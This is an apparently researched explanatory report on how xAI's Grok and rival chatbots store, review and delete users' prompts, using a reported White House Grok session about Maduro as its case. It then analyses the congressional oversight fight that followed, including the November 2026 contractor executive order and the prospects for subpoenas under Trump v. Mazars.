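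Automated systems analyse the chats, and employees can read some of them. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the consumer terms that took effect on April 10, allowed "a limited number" of authorised staff to review chats to improve the product, investigate misuse or security incidents, and meet legal obligations. The October 27 consumer edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) omits the words "a limited number", though this may be a drafting change rather than a sign of more reviewers. Because staff may read ordinary questions to improve the product, an employee could see a prompt even if nothing about it looked suspicious.

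Consumers also grant xAI an "irrevocable, perpetual" right to use, copy and distribute their chats for any purpose, and to display them in public forums. The company presumably wants broad legal protection and has no plan to publish everyone's conversations. The clause conflicts with the Presidential Records Act when the chats are official. Users must promise that they have the rights needed to submit their text, but if a prompt belongs to the United States, an aide probably has no authority to license it to xAI.

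The April terms included a clause for government bodies whose officials used consumer Grok for work. It exempted those bodies from the parts on Texas law and Texas courts if they could not legally accept those parts, but it did not change who could read the chats.

Users who log in can choose whether xAI trains its models on their chats. According to the FAQ, opting out covers only new conversations, and xAI may still train on feedback that a user gives afterward. People who use Grok without logging in may be unable to opt out, at least in the United States. A model is unlikely to repeat a single question word for word after training on it, but staff who prepare the training data may see the original.

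An ordinary Grok chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and xAI then takes up to 30 days to remove it. Grok also has a "Private Chat" mode, which hides the conversation from the user's history, keeps it out of training and deletes it within 30 days. A privacy policy of May 5, 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allows the company to keep a deleted chat longer for legal, compliance or safety reasons. The FAQ adds an exception for chats that xAI has separated from the user's account and identity.

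A chat could also be lost if its account went unused. Under the October terms, xAI may delete an account without notice after 120 days of inactivity. The April terms set the limit at a year and exempted paid accounts. If somebody had opened a free account for the December session and never used it again, the April terms would have protected it until December 2026, but under the October terms xAI could delete it by October 27. There is no evidence that xAI changed the limit with the session in mind, but the shorter limit is another reason Raskin and Garcia should have sent xAI a separate request to preserve the chat.

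Grok inside the social network X is subject to X's own terms, not these. The X terms dated November 15, 2024 remained in force until January 15, 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, so they applied in December 2025. AARP, the American organisation for older people, tells X users to untick a box if they do not want Grok to train on their conversations, which implies that the box is ticked by default. X promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons.

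### Business, government and classified versions

Companies can buy Grok as a business subscription or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). The business edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), also dated October 27, is much stricter than the consumer one. xAI agrees not to train models on customers' prompts and outputs, "subject to disclosures to Customer" and to settings the customer controls. It deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days of the end of a session, unless the customer agrees to another period, the law requires a longer one, or xAI needs the material for safety, security or an investigation. During that time it may examine chats for fraud, abuse and security risks.

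API customers have a stricter option, zero data retention. Under it, xAI deletes the prompt and output when it delivers the answer or an hour after the model finishes, whichever comes first, and keeps no backup. xAI warns customers that it will then have nothing to produce in response to a subpoena.

This option would reduce the White House's risk of a leak but increase its risk of losing records. The only copy would be the one the White House saved, so if an aide failed to save an exchange, neither the National Archives nor a congressional committee could get it from xAI. The White House could address both concerns by using zero retention and automatically archiving every exchange on its own network.

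SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), effective September 22, requires business customers to use the zero-retention API for all personal data. Under European privacy law, personal data can include a public figure's name. On a strict reading, even asking about a named foreign leader through the ordinary business chat could break the agreement, and few customers can be following the rule exactly.

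The addendum requires xAI to give customers 15 days' notice before adding an outside company that processes their personal data, and to report a security breach within 48 hours where feasible. But its definition of such companies excludes xAI's own "employees, contractors, or consultants", so a White House lawyer who checked only the published list of these companies could miss individual contractors with access to chats.

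Government terms are normally the business terms, changed where federal purchasing rules do not allow them. In the version of xAI's terms that Carahsoft offers to federal buyers, xAI can make only minor changes to its acceptable use policy without a new agreement, and a GSA contracting officer must review any separate terms for test features. An individual order can set its own retention period, so the general terms would not establish how long xAI kept a particular office's prompts. A FedRAMP authorisation, which Grok lacked, would not establish this either.

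On a classified network, the vendor supplies a copy of the model and the government or a cleared cloud company runs it on computers cut off from the public internet, so prompts never reach the vendor's ordinary servers. In May 2024, for example, Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret network, where the model could read files but not learn from them. Government administrators, security auditors and the cloud company's cleared staff may still be able to read prompts, and so may cleared vendor engineers who maintain the system. Grok's role in Project Maven suggests that xAI could supply such a version by June 2026, but nobody has reported that the White House Office had one.

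| Route for Grok | Training on prompts | How long xAI keeps the text | Who at xAI could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Allowed unless the user opts out or uses Private Chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff, including those improving the product |
| Business account or ordinary API | No, subject to disclosures and settings | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Staff dealing with security, abuse or compliance |
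| Zero-retention API | No | An hour at most | Nobody once xAI has deleted it |
| Government version | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |
| Classified network | Normally none by the vendor | Normally never reaches xAI's own servers | Only cleared staff, if the government lets them in |

### The Maduro question by two routes

If Trump had typed his reported question about Maduro's capture into the ordinary Grok app, then a day later xAI would have had the question, the answer and everything else from the session, along with the account holder's name, the time, the type of phone and probably a location in or near Washington. It would still have had all of this after 30 days, unless the account holder had deleted the chat or used Private Chat.

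Even if a user had deleted the chat right away, xAI might still have had it at the time of the January 3 raid. xAI has up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat, so if the meeting took place after December 4, that deadline would have fallen after the raid. The company may well delete chats sooner, but a user could not have counted on it.

If Trump had used a government version of Grok under the standard business terms, xAI would still have had the question and answer a day later, listed under the government customer's account. It could not normally have trained on them. After 30 days it should have had neither, unless somebody had flagged the chat or the law required xAI to keep it. With zero retention, xAI would no longer have had the text by the next day. It might still have had technical or billing records showing that the customer had used Grok. This assumes that the 2026 business terms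 resemble those of December 2025, which is likely for training, since the 2025 FAQ contained the same promise, but less certain for retention.

Plenty of people may have been asking chatbots what would happen if Maduro fell, so the question was valuable only to someone who knew, or could guess, that the President was asking it.

xAI removes names from some stored chats, but that would have been weak protection. Trump reportedly spent the same session asking about his presidency and legacy, so a reader could have guessed who he was. If Musk had lent him an account, xAI would have logged the chat under Musk's name, and a reviewer might have thought the question was Musk's. Lending the account would also have broken xAI's rule against sharing accounts. A government account would have had better terms, but it would have identified the question as coming from the government for as long as xAI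 kept it.

There is no evidence that anyone at xAI read the chat.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The other vendors draw a similar line between consumers and businesses. Jennifer King and colleagues studied privacy policies and found that six leading American companies used consumers' inputs to improve their models, according to a summary by Stanford HAI. Some of the six offered no way to opt out.

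As of late 2025, OpenAI trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. It kept conversations until the user deleted them, then normally removed them within 30 days. Under its business terms, OpenAI may use customers' content only to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies.

Under a consumer policy that took effect on October 8, 2025, Anthropic began training on Claude chats if users allowed it. It keeps those users' chats for up to five years, and chats that users delete or do not offer for training for about 30 days. It may keep chats that break its rules for longer. In *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promises customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content".

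Confidential information entered by mistake is hardest to remove under Google's consumer rules. As of late 2025, Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default. If human reviewers had seen a chat, however, Google could keep a copy for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the chat. Google warned users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. It promised business customers that nobody outside their organisation would review their chats, or train models on them, without permission.

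A company's promise not to keep data can also change when it releases a new model. In 2026 Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several business customers had zero-retention agreements, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, because a company cannot investigate dangerous uses of a powerful model if it keeps no evidence of them. But if the White House had approved Claude because of zero retention, it would have needed to check the terms again before switching models.

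All four companies also hand over data when the law compels them to. In its business addendum, SpaceXSI promises to check whether a government demand is lawful and to disclose no more than it must, but this promise does not let the customer block a disclosure.

### Documented exposures

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, a DOGE staffer who had worked with sensitive databases at several agencies, published code on GitHub that contained a private key for xAI's API. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key gave access to at least 52 of the company's models and still worked after the code was removed. An API key is like a password that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copied this one could have sent prompts to the models, but there was no report that it gave access to other people's stored chats. The leak is better evidence of how Elez handled credentials than of how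 well xAI protected prompts.

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, so strangers could find them by searching. The users had pressed a "share" button, which created a web page for the chat. xAI's FAQ warned that search engines might index links that users posted publicly. But according to Forbes, the button itself gave no warning, and people who thought they were sending a chat to one friend had in effect published it. An aide could make the same mistake when sharing an answer with a colleague, even if the vendor's servers were secure.

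A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright suit by The New York Times. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API traffic, but not the Enterprise version or zero-retention customers. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. The court later ordered the company to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. A White House aide who deleted a chat from a consumer account that summer might have assumed it would be gone in a month, but OpenAI had to keep it for a lawsuit unrelated to the government.

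In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was sending customers' entire code collections to company storage on Google's cloud. In one test, Axios reported, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Some of the collections may have contained passwords. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything users had uploaded, and the company said it never retained the code of zero-retention customers. It remained unclear how many people the uploads had affected, whether anyone had looked at the files, or how customers could check that xAI had deleted them.

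Of the four cases, Grok Build is the most relevant to a White House security review. Only a technical test can show how much the software sends, because the written terms cover what a company may do with text after it arrives. The uploads apparently stopped without users installing an update, so the company could change the product's behaviour remotely, and a test's results might not hold a month later.

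### Which security rules bind the White House

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to protect their information by assessing the risks of their systems, applying security standards and reporting serious incidents. FedRAMP adds checks for cloud services. The budget office also issued two memos on AI in April 2025. In a letter that month, posted by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 48 House Democrats noted that the memos still discouraged vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data.

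These rules clearly bind the Treasury and the Agriculture Department when their staff use Grok, but it is less clear whether they bind the White House Office. The security law defines an "agency" to include the Executive Office of the President. The Freedom of Information Act uses the same phrase, and in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980) the Supreme Court held that the phrase did not cover the President's immediate personal staff or units whose only job is to advise the President. A court would probably read the security law the same way, so that it binds the budget office, which has duties of its own, but not the President's closest aides. Under a 2008 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, the Privacy Act does not cover those aides either.

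The White House Office largely makes its own security rules. In 2015 President Obama created the position of director of White House information technology to coordinate the offices that run the President's networks, including military and Secret Service units. The military units must still follow Defense Department rules. No White House policy on chatbots is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House network blocks Grok or whether staff may use it on their own phones.

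The rules for classified information apply more widely. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, covers any part of the executive branch that receives classified material, including the White House Office. Aides may put classified information only into systems approved for it, which rules out consumer chatbots. They can be prosecuted for mishandling it, so an aide who knew of the plan to seize Maduro could have faced charges for typing it into Grok.

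Trump's position was different because the order is a presidential directive, which a President can change or waive. If he typed the question himself, he may not have broken any security rule, even if an aide typing the same words would have committed a breach.

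## What followed, from October 29 to early December 2026

The White House's only known reply to the letter came from an unnamed official, who told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". Raw Story's *Trump faces demand for answers over his secret 'deeply disturbing' habit* (2026) repeated the statement early on October 29. Over the next five weeks, Democrats won control of Congress, and the White House took several steps to limit what a Democratic Congress could find out.

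### What the statement leaves unanswered

The word "required" makes the official's sentence hard to interpret. An official who accepted the Justice Department's opinion against the Presidential Records Act could say that the White House kept every required record even if it had kept very few. This applies especially to Trump's own chats, because the court's injunction bound his staff but not him.

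The statement addresses only one of the briefing topics, retention, and only in general terms. The official did not say whether Trump had been seeking Grok's advice, which was the opening question of the letter that House Judiciary Democrats (2026) posted. The official also did not say whether the White House regards prompts as presidential records, whether anyone had saved the December session, or which vendors the White House uses and on what terms.

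How often Trump consults Grok also remains unclear. According to Raw Story's summary of the TIME profile, close advisers were alarmed by how much weight he gave the chatbot, and one aide said Trump had often already made up his mind because of it. If the aide is right, the session with Musk was part of a habit, and the lawmakers had more reason to ask about record keeping. But the aide is unnamed, and the summary gives no example of a decision Trump made because of Grok.

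Musk did not immediately respond to Raw Story, and the White House did not immediately respond to AFP, whose report appeared in The Korea Times. Neither report included comment from xAI or the two committees' Republican chairs, and Kimmins quoted none. No later reply from any of them is publicly known.

### The election and the November 11 deadline

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3 and were due to take control of the House and the Senate in January 2027. Inquisitr's *White House counsel Will Scharf warns some House probes could be criminal* (2026) described Garcia as the expected chair of the Oversight Committee. Garcia told administration officials to "lawyer up". Raskin was in line to chair the Judiciary Committee, as Cortellessa had noted before the vote.

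The election result gave neither of them new power immediately. Both remained ranking members until the new Congress met, and the House still had to approve its committee chairs formally. But the result did change the White House's calculations. In October, officials who ignored a ranking member risked a critical press release. In November, they were dealing with two people who would probably be able to issue subpoenas within two months. That gave the White House a reason to offer a briefing and settle the easier questions early, but also a reason to hold everything back, since if it expected to bargain over documents, it might not want to give any away first.

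The deadline passed on November 11. As of December 6, there was no public record of a briefing, a written answer or a follow-up letter about the chatbots. This is weak evidence of what happened. The lawmakers had asked for a private meeting, which could have taken place without an announcement, although Garcia was issuing statements on oversight all month and would have had little reason to keep a briefing quiet. The White House may also have ignored the request or still been considering it, and no one has reported that it refused.

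On the morning of the deadline, ABC News' *Top White House lawyer warns Democrats* (2026) reported on a different letter, which Will Scharf had sent to Garcia two days earlier. Scharf was by then White House counsel, a post David Warrington had held in April. Scharf warned that Democrats' threats of oversight could become criminal. Garcia called the warning baseless, according to Inquisitr. The passages quoted in the press do not mention Grok, so there is no good reason to read the letter as a reply to the briefing request.

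The fullest quotations are in *White House Counsel Shreds Robert Garcia's 'Lawyer Up' Campaign as 'Blatant Criminality'* (Barth, 2026), a California Globe article openly hostile to Garcia. Scharf relied on *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court called investigations conducted solely to punish people, or for the investigators' own aggrandisement, "indefensible". He then quoted Democrats' boasts as evidence of their motives. One had promised to "toss" subpoenas "like candy", and another wanted to see a Cabinet official "squirm".

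Those remarks were unwise, but *Watkins* helps Scharf less than he suggests. In the same opinion, the Court said that Congress has broad power to investigate how existing laws are working, and that bad motives alone do not invalidate an investigation that serves a legislative purpose. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for their legislative acts, and the Supreme Court held in 1975 that issuing a subpoena is a legislative act. A subpoena about chatbots would be fairly easy to defend as legislative, because Congress last updated the rule on private messaging accounts in 2014 and might well want to know whether the rule should cover chatbots.

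### The White House counsel's general position

On November 16 Scharf told federal agencies that they needed approval from the counsel's office and the White House legislative affairs office before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to an AP report published by ABC News, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). GSA had negotiated the government's Grok offer, and the Agriculture Department had sponsored xAI's security application. Questioning their officials would have been one way for the chatbot inquiry to learn about vendors without going through the White House.

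Two days later Garcia sent letters telling members of Trump's circle, including Trump's two older sons, Vice President Vance and Attorney General Todd Blanche, to preserve documents. Scharf replied the same day to the ranking members of several House and Senate committees, as Gooding reported in *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight*. He wrote that the Democrats did not yet hold power, so officials did not need to honour their requests, and that the letters were meant "to harass and aggrandize". He also complained that some of them implied, without evidence, that thousands of government employees were conspiring to destroy documents.

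This is the closest thing to a White House position on the October 28 letter. Raskin and Garcia had also written as ranking members and demanded preservation, so Scharf's reasoning would apply to them. But Gooding does not mention the Grok letter, and a general rebuff three weeks later is not a decision on the requested briefing.

Scharf was right that the Democrats could not compel anyone in November, but his tone was much colder than the Justice Department's in its 2019 opinion on such requests. His argument also does not affect any duty to preserve chats, because such a duty does not depend on a letter from Democrats.

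### The November 20 order on contractors

Late on Friday, November 20, the White House issued an executive order affecting the vendors, the other possible source of the chats. The order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), cites the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets a President set policies for government purchasing.

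Under the order, a contractor that receives a request from Congress about its executive branch work or communications must immediately tell the White House and the agency that hired it. This requirement covers pending and future requests, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must then "abide by any instructions" about what to withhold. If it disobeys, agencies must consider cancelling its contracts, or suspending or debarring it, which would shut it out of new government work. The rules also apply to subcontractors, and AP put the number of affected businesses in the tens of thousands.

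The administration gave two reasons, confidentiality and efficiency. Officials have to discuss sensitive matters with contractors, and the administration predicted in the order that they would be "chilled" from doing so if Congress could obtain the discussions. It also argued that contractors who know less do worse work, and that the government might have to stop using them for some purposes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the aim as protecting executive privileges from "congressional overreach". In the order, the administration also accused congressional leaders of "harassing" private companies that work for the government.

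Garcia called it a "blatant attack on Congress' constitutional right to conduct oversight" and asked what the White House was trying to hide. Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, told Will that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". She added that whistleblower law would not protect a company, because it covers people who report misconduct to Congress but does not stop an agency from dropping a contractor that complied with an oversight request.

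In *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, Tillipman (2026) described contractors as choosing between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (Ahdout, 2026) warned that companies may have to risk contempt of Congress by denying requests for information. Most contractors would probably obey the White House, because an agency can suspend them quickly, while contempt takes months and depends on prosecutors who work for the President.

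The early reports by AP and Will mention no lawsuit against the order and quote no outside lawyer defending it. But there is a fair argument for requiring contractors to give notice, as part of the order does. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the government had asked for its help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington did not rule outright for either side. It told them to negotiate, and in 1977 it set out a procedure for congressional staff to check a sample of the documents. The government could bring that case only because it knew about the subpoena.

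The duty to follow instructions is much harder to justify. In the AT&T case the government had to persuade a judge, whereas the order lets the White House threaten a company's contracts before any judge has considered whether the material is privileged. The efficiency argument may not be enough either. In 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts ruled against President Biden when he used the same purchasing law to require vaccinations for contractors' staff, because the requirement had too little to do with buying goods and services. Controlling what companies tell Congress seems at least as remote from purchasing.

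No source links the order to the October 28 letter. AP presented the order as part of a broader effort to resist Democratic investigations and noted that federal money had gone to companies linked to Trump's family. Will mentioned recent testimony by executives of the software company Oracle about a troubled health records system. These were bigger and more immediate concerns for the White House than a request for a briefing on Grok.

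### Would the order cover a consumer Grok account?

The order applies to xAI, which is a federal contractor because of its Defense Department contract. It is less clear whether the order would apply to a House committee's 2027 subpoena for the December 2025 session if someone had used an ordinary consumer account.

A consumer chat is not contract work, since xAI would have supplied Grok under the terms that any member of the public accepts, and the government may have paid nothing. If the order applies at all, it is because the request concerns "communications". Read narrowly, that word covers a contractor's dealings with the officials who hired it, such as emails about a project. This reading fits the order's stated purpose of letting officials share sensitive information with the companies doing the government's work, and it would put the subpoena outside the order.

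The White House could argue for a broader reading, under which a President's question to Grok is an executive branch communication stored on a contractor's servers. But it would then be treating the chat as official, which is what Raskin and Garcia have said all along. If the White House called the chat private to avoid the Presidential Records Act, it would have trouble claiming that the order protected it. The argument would be weaker still if Musk had typed the questions into his own account.

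The narrower reading is probably the better one, but xAI might not want to rely on it. The company belongs to the same business group as SpaceX, a far larger government contractor, and federal rules allow an agency to extend a debarment to a contractor's affiliates. Notifying the White House would be easy for xAI, so a committee should expect the White House to learn of any subpoena, whichever reading is correct.

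A subpoena for xAI's federal contracts, its retention settings for government customers or its emails with GSA would be much easier to classify, because it would plainly concern executive branch work. A careful committee might send separate subpoenas about consumer accounts and contracts, so that a dispute over the contracts would not delay the request about consumer accounts.

The order would not cancel the subpoena in either case, because a President cannot release a company from a legal duty to Congress by threatening its contracts. To block the subpoena, the White House would have to claim privilege or raise some other legal objection, which a court could reject.

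### Subpoenas in 2027 and the Mazars test

Garcia and Raskin would probably start by resending the request as chairs, and could issue subpoenas if talks failed. The White House would be the obvious source for the retention policy, the list of approved chatbots and the names of the people at the December meeting. The vendors would be better placed to supply account details, access logs and any surviving chats.

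A committee chair's request under the Presidential Records Act would be of little use for obtaining Trump's chats, because the National Archives takes custody of them only when he leaves office.

Courts would probably judge a subpoena for the chats by the test from *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). Three House committees had subpoenaed Trump's accountants and two banks for his financial records. The Supreme Court held that Congress may subpoena a President's personal papers, but that courts must look at such demands more carefully than at ordinary ones, even when a third party holds the papers. It told them to consider in particular:

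- whether Congress's legislative purpose really requires the President's papers, or other sources could supply the information;
- whether the subpoena is any broader than it needs to be;
- how detailed and substantial Congress's evidence of its purpose is;
- how heavily the subpoena burdens the President, given that it comes from a political rival.

A demand for all of Trump's chats with Grok would probably fail. A committee considering a law on chatbot records mainly needs to know whether the White House saves prompts, and it can learn that from the written policy and the staff who run the system. A demand for the exchanges about Venezuela from one session in December 2025 would do better on breadth and burden, since it might involve only a few pages. It would be weakest on the first consideration, because Congress can write a retention rule without knowing what Grok said about Maduro.

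The committee could answer that it needs to see whether a President's prompts reveal military plans before it decides how strict the rule should be. That argument is reasonable, but for now it would rest on what one unnamed official told a magazine. Sworn testimony that the session took place, or confirmation from xAI that the account existed, would give a judge much stronger evidence.

Raskin and Garcia insist that Trump's chats are official. If they are right, the White House must preserve the chats but may also find it easier to withhold them. *Mazars* concerned personal papers, and the Court distinguished them from official communications protected by executive privilege, for which Congress has to show a greater need. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to give a Senate committee some of Nixon's tapes because the committee had not shown that they were "demonstrably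 critical" to its work.

Privilege might still not apply. It protects confidential advice from a President's advisers, and Musk was present in December 2025 as a private citizen. If he also lent the account, the White House would have to explain why his company's record of a conversation he witnessed should count as a confidential presidential communication. No court is known to have decided a similar case.

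A vendor could also object under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when online services may disclose the contents of users' messages and does not list congressional subpoenas among its exceptions. Whether the law covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. A committee could avoid most of this dispute by asking first for dates, account types and access logs, or by obtaining the user's consent.

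### Enforcing a subpoena

A vendor might comply with a subpoena, particularly if the White House did not object. If it refused, the House could hold its executives in contempt and refer them for prosecution. Blanche's Justice Department would be unlikely to charge anyone for following the President's instructions. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a charge, so executives who defied a subpoena in 2027 could still be charged under the next President, unless Trump pardoned them first. That gives a vendor's lawyers some reason to take a subpoena seriously even if the White House tells them to ignore it.

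A lawsuit would be slow. The House subpoenaed Trump's financial records in April 2019, and his accounting firm, Mazars, began handing them over only after a settlement in September 2022. The House Judiciary Committee also subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified behind closed doors in June 2021. If a dispute began in January 2027 and lasted as long as the one over Trump's financial records, it would end in mid-2030, well after his term.

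The Senate may have a better route to the vendors than the House, which has no equivalent to a federal statute that lets Senate committees ask a court in Washington to enforce subpoenas against private individuals. Those individuals could include a company's executives. The statute generally excludes executive branch officials acting in their official capacity, so it would help little against White House staff. A Democratic Senate committee would have to take up the inquiry, and none is publicly known to have done so.

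Congress could also use its control of spending, for example by making part of the White House's budget depend on a written policy for chatbot records. Trump could veto the bill, but the White House needs its annual funding, so a modest condition might be worth accepting. This would not produce the December chat, but it could help ensure that future chats are saved.

Each chamber can also detain people who defy it, but neither has done so since the 1930s, and detaining an AI executive over a chat log would be an unusual use of that power.

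Musk's testimony might be the quickest way to learn about the session. He could say who typed the questions and whose account they used, and neither answer would require Trump's papers. The order on contractors may not cover him as an individual witness, but it could affect him through his companies. He could refuse to appear, and the White House could try to claim privilege over what Trump said to him. That claim would be weaker than it would be for an aide, because Musk had left government by then.
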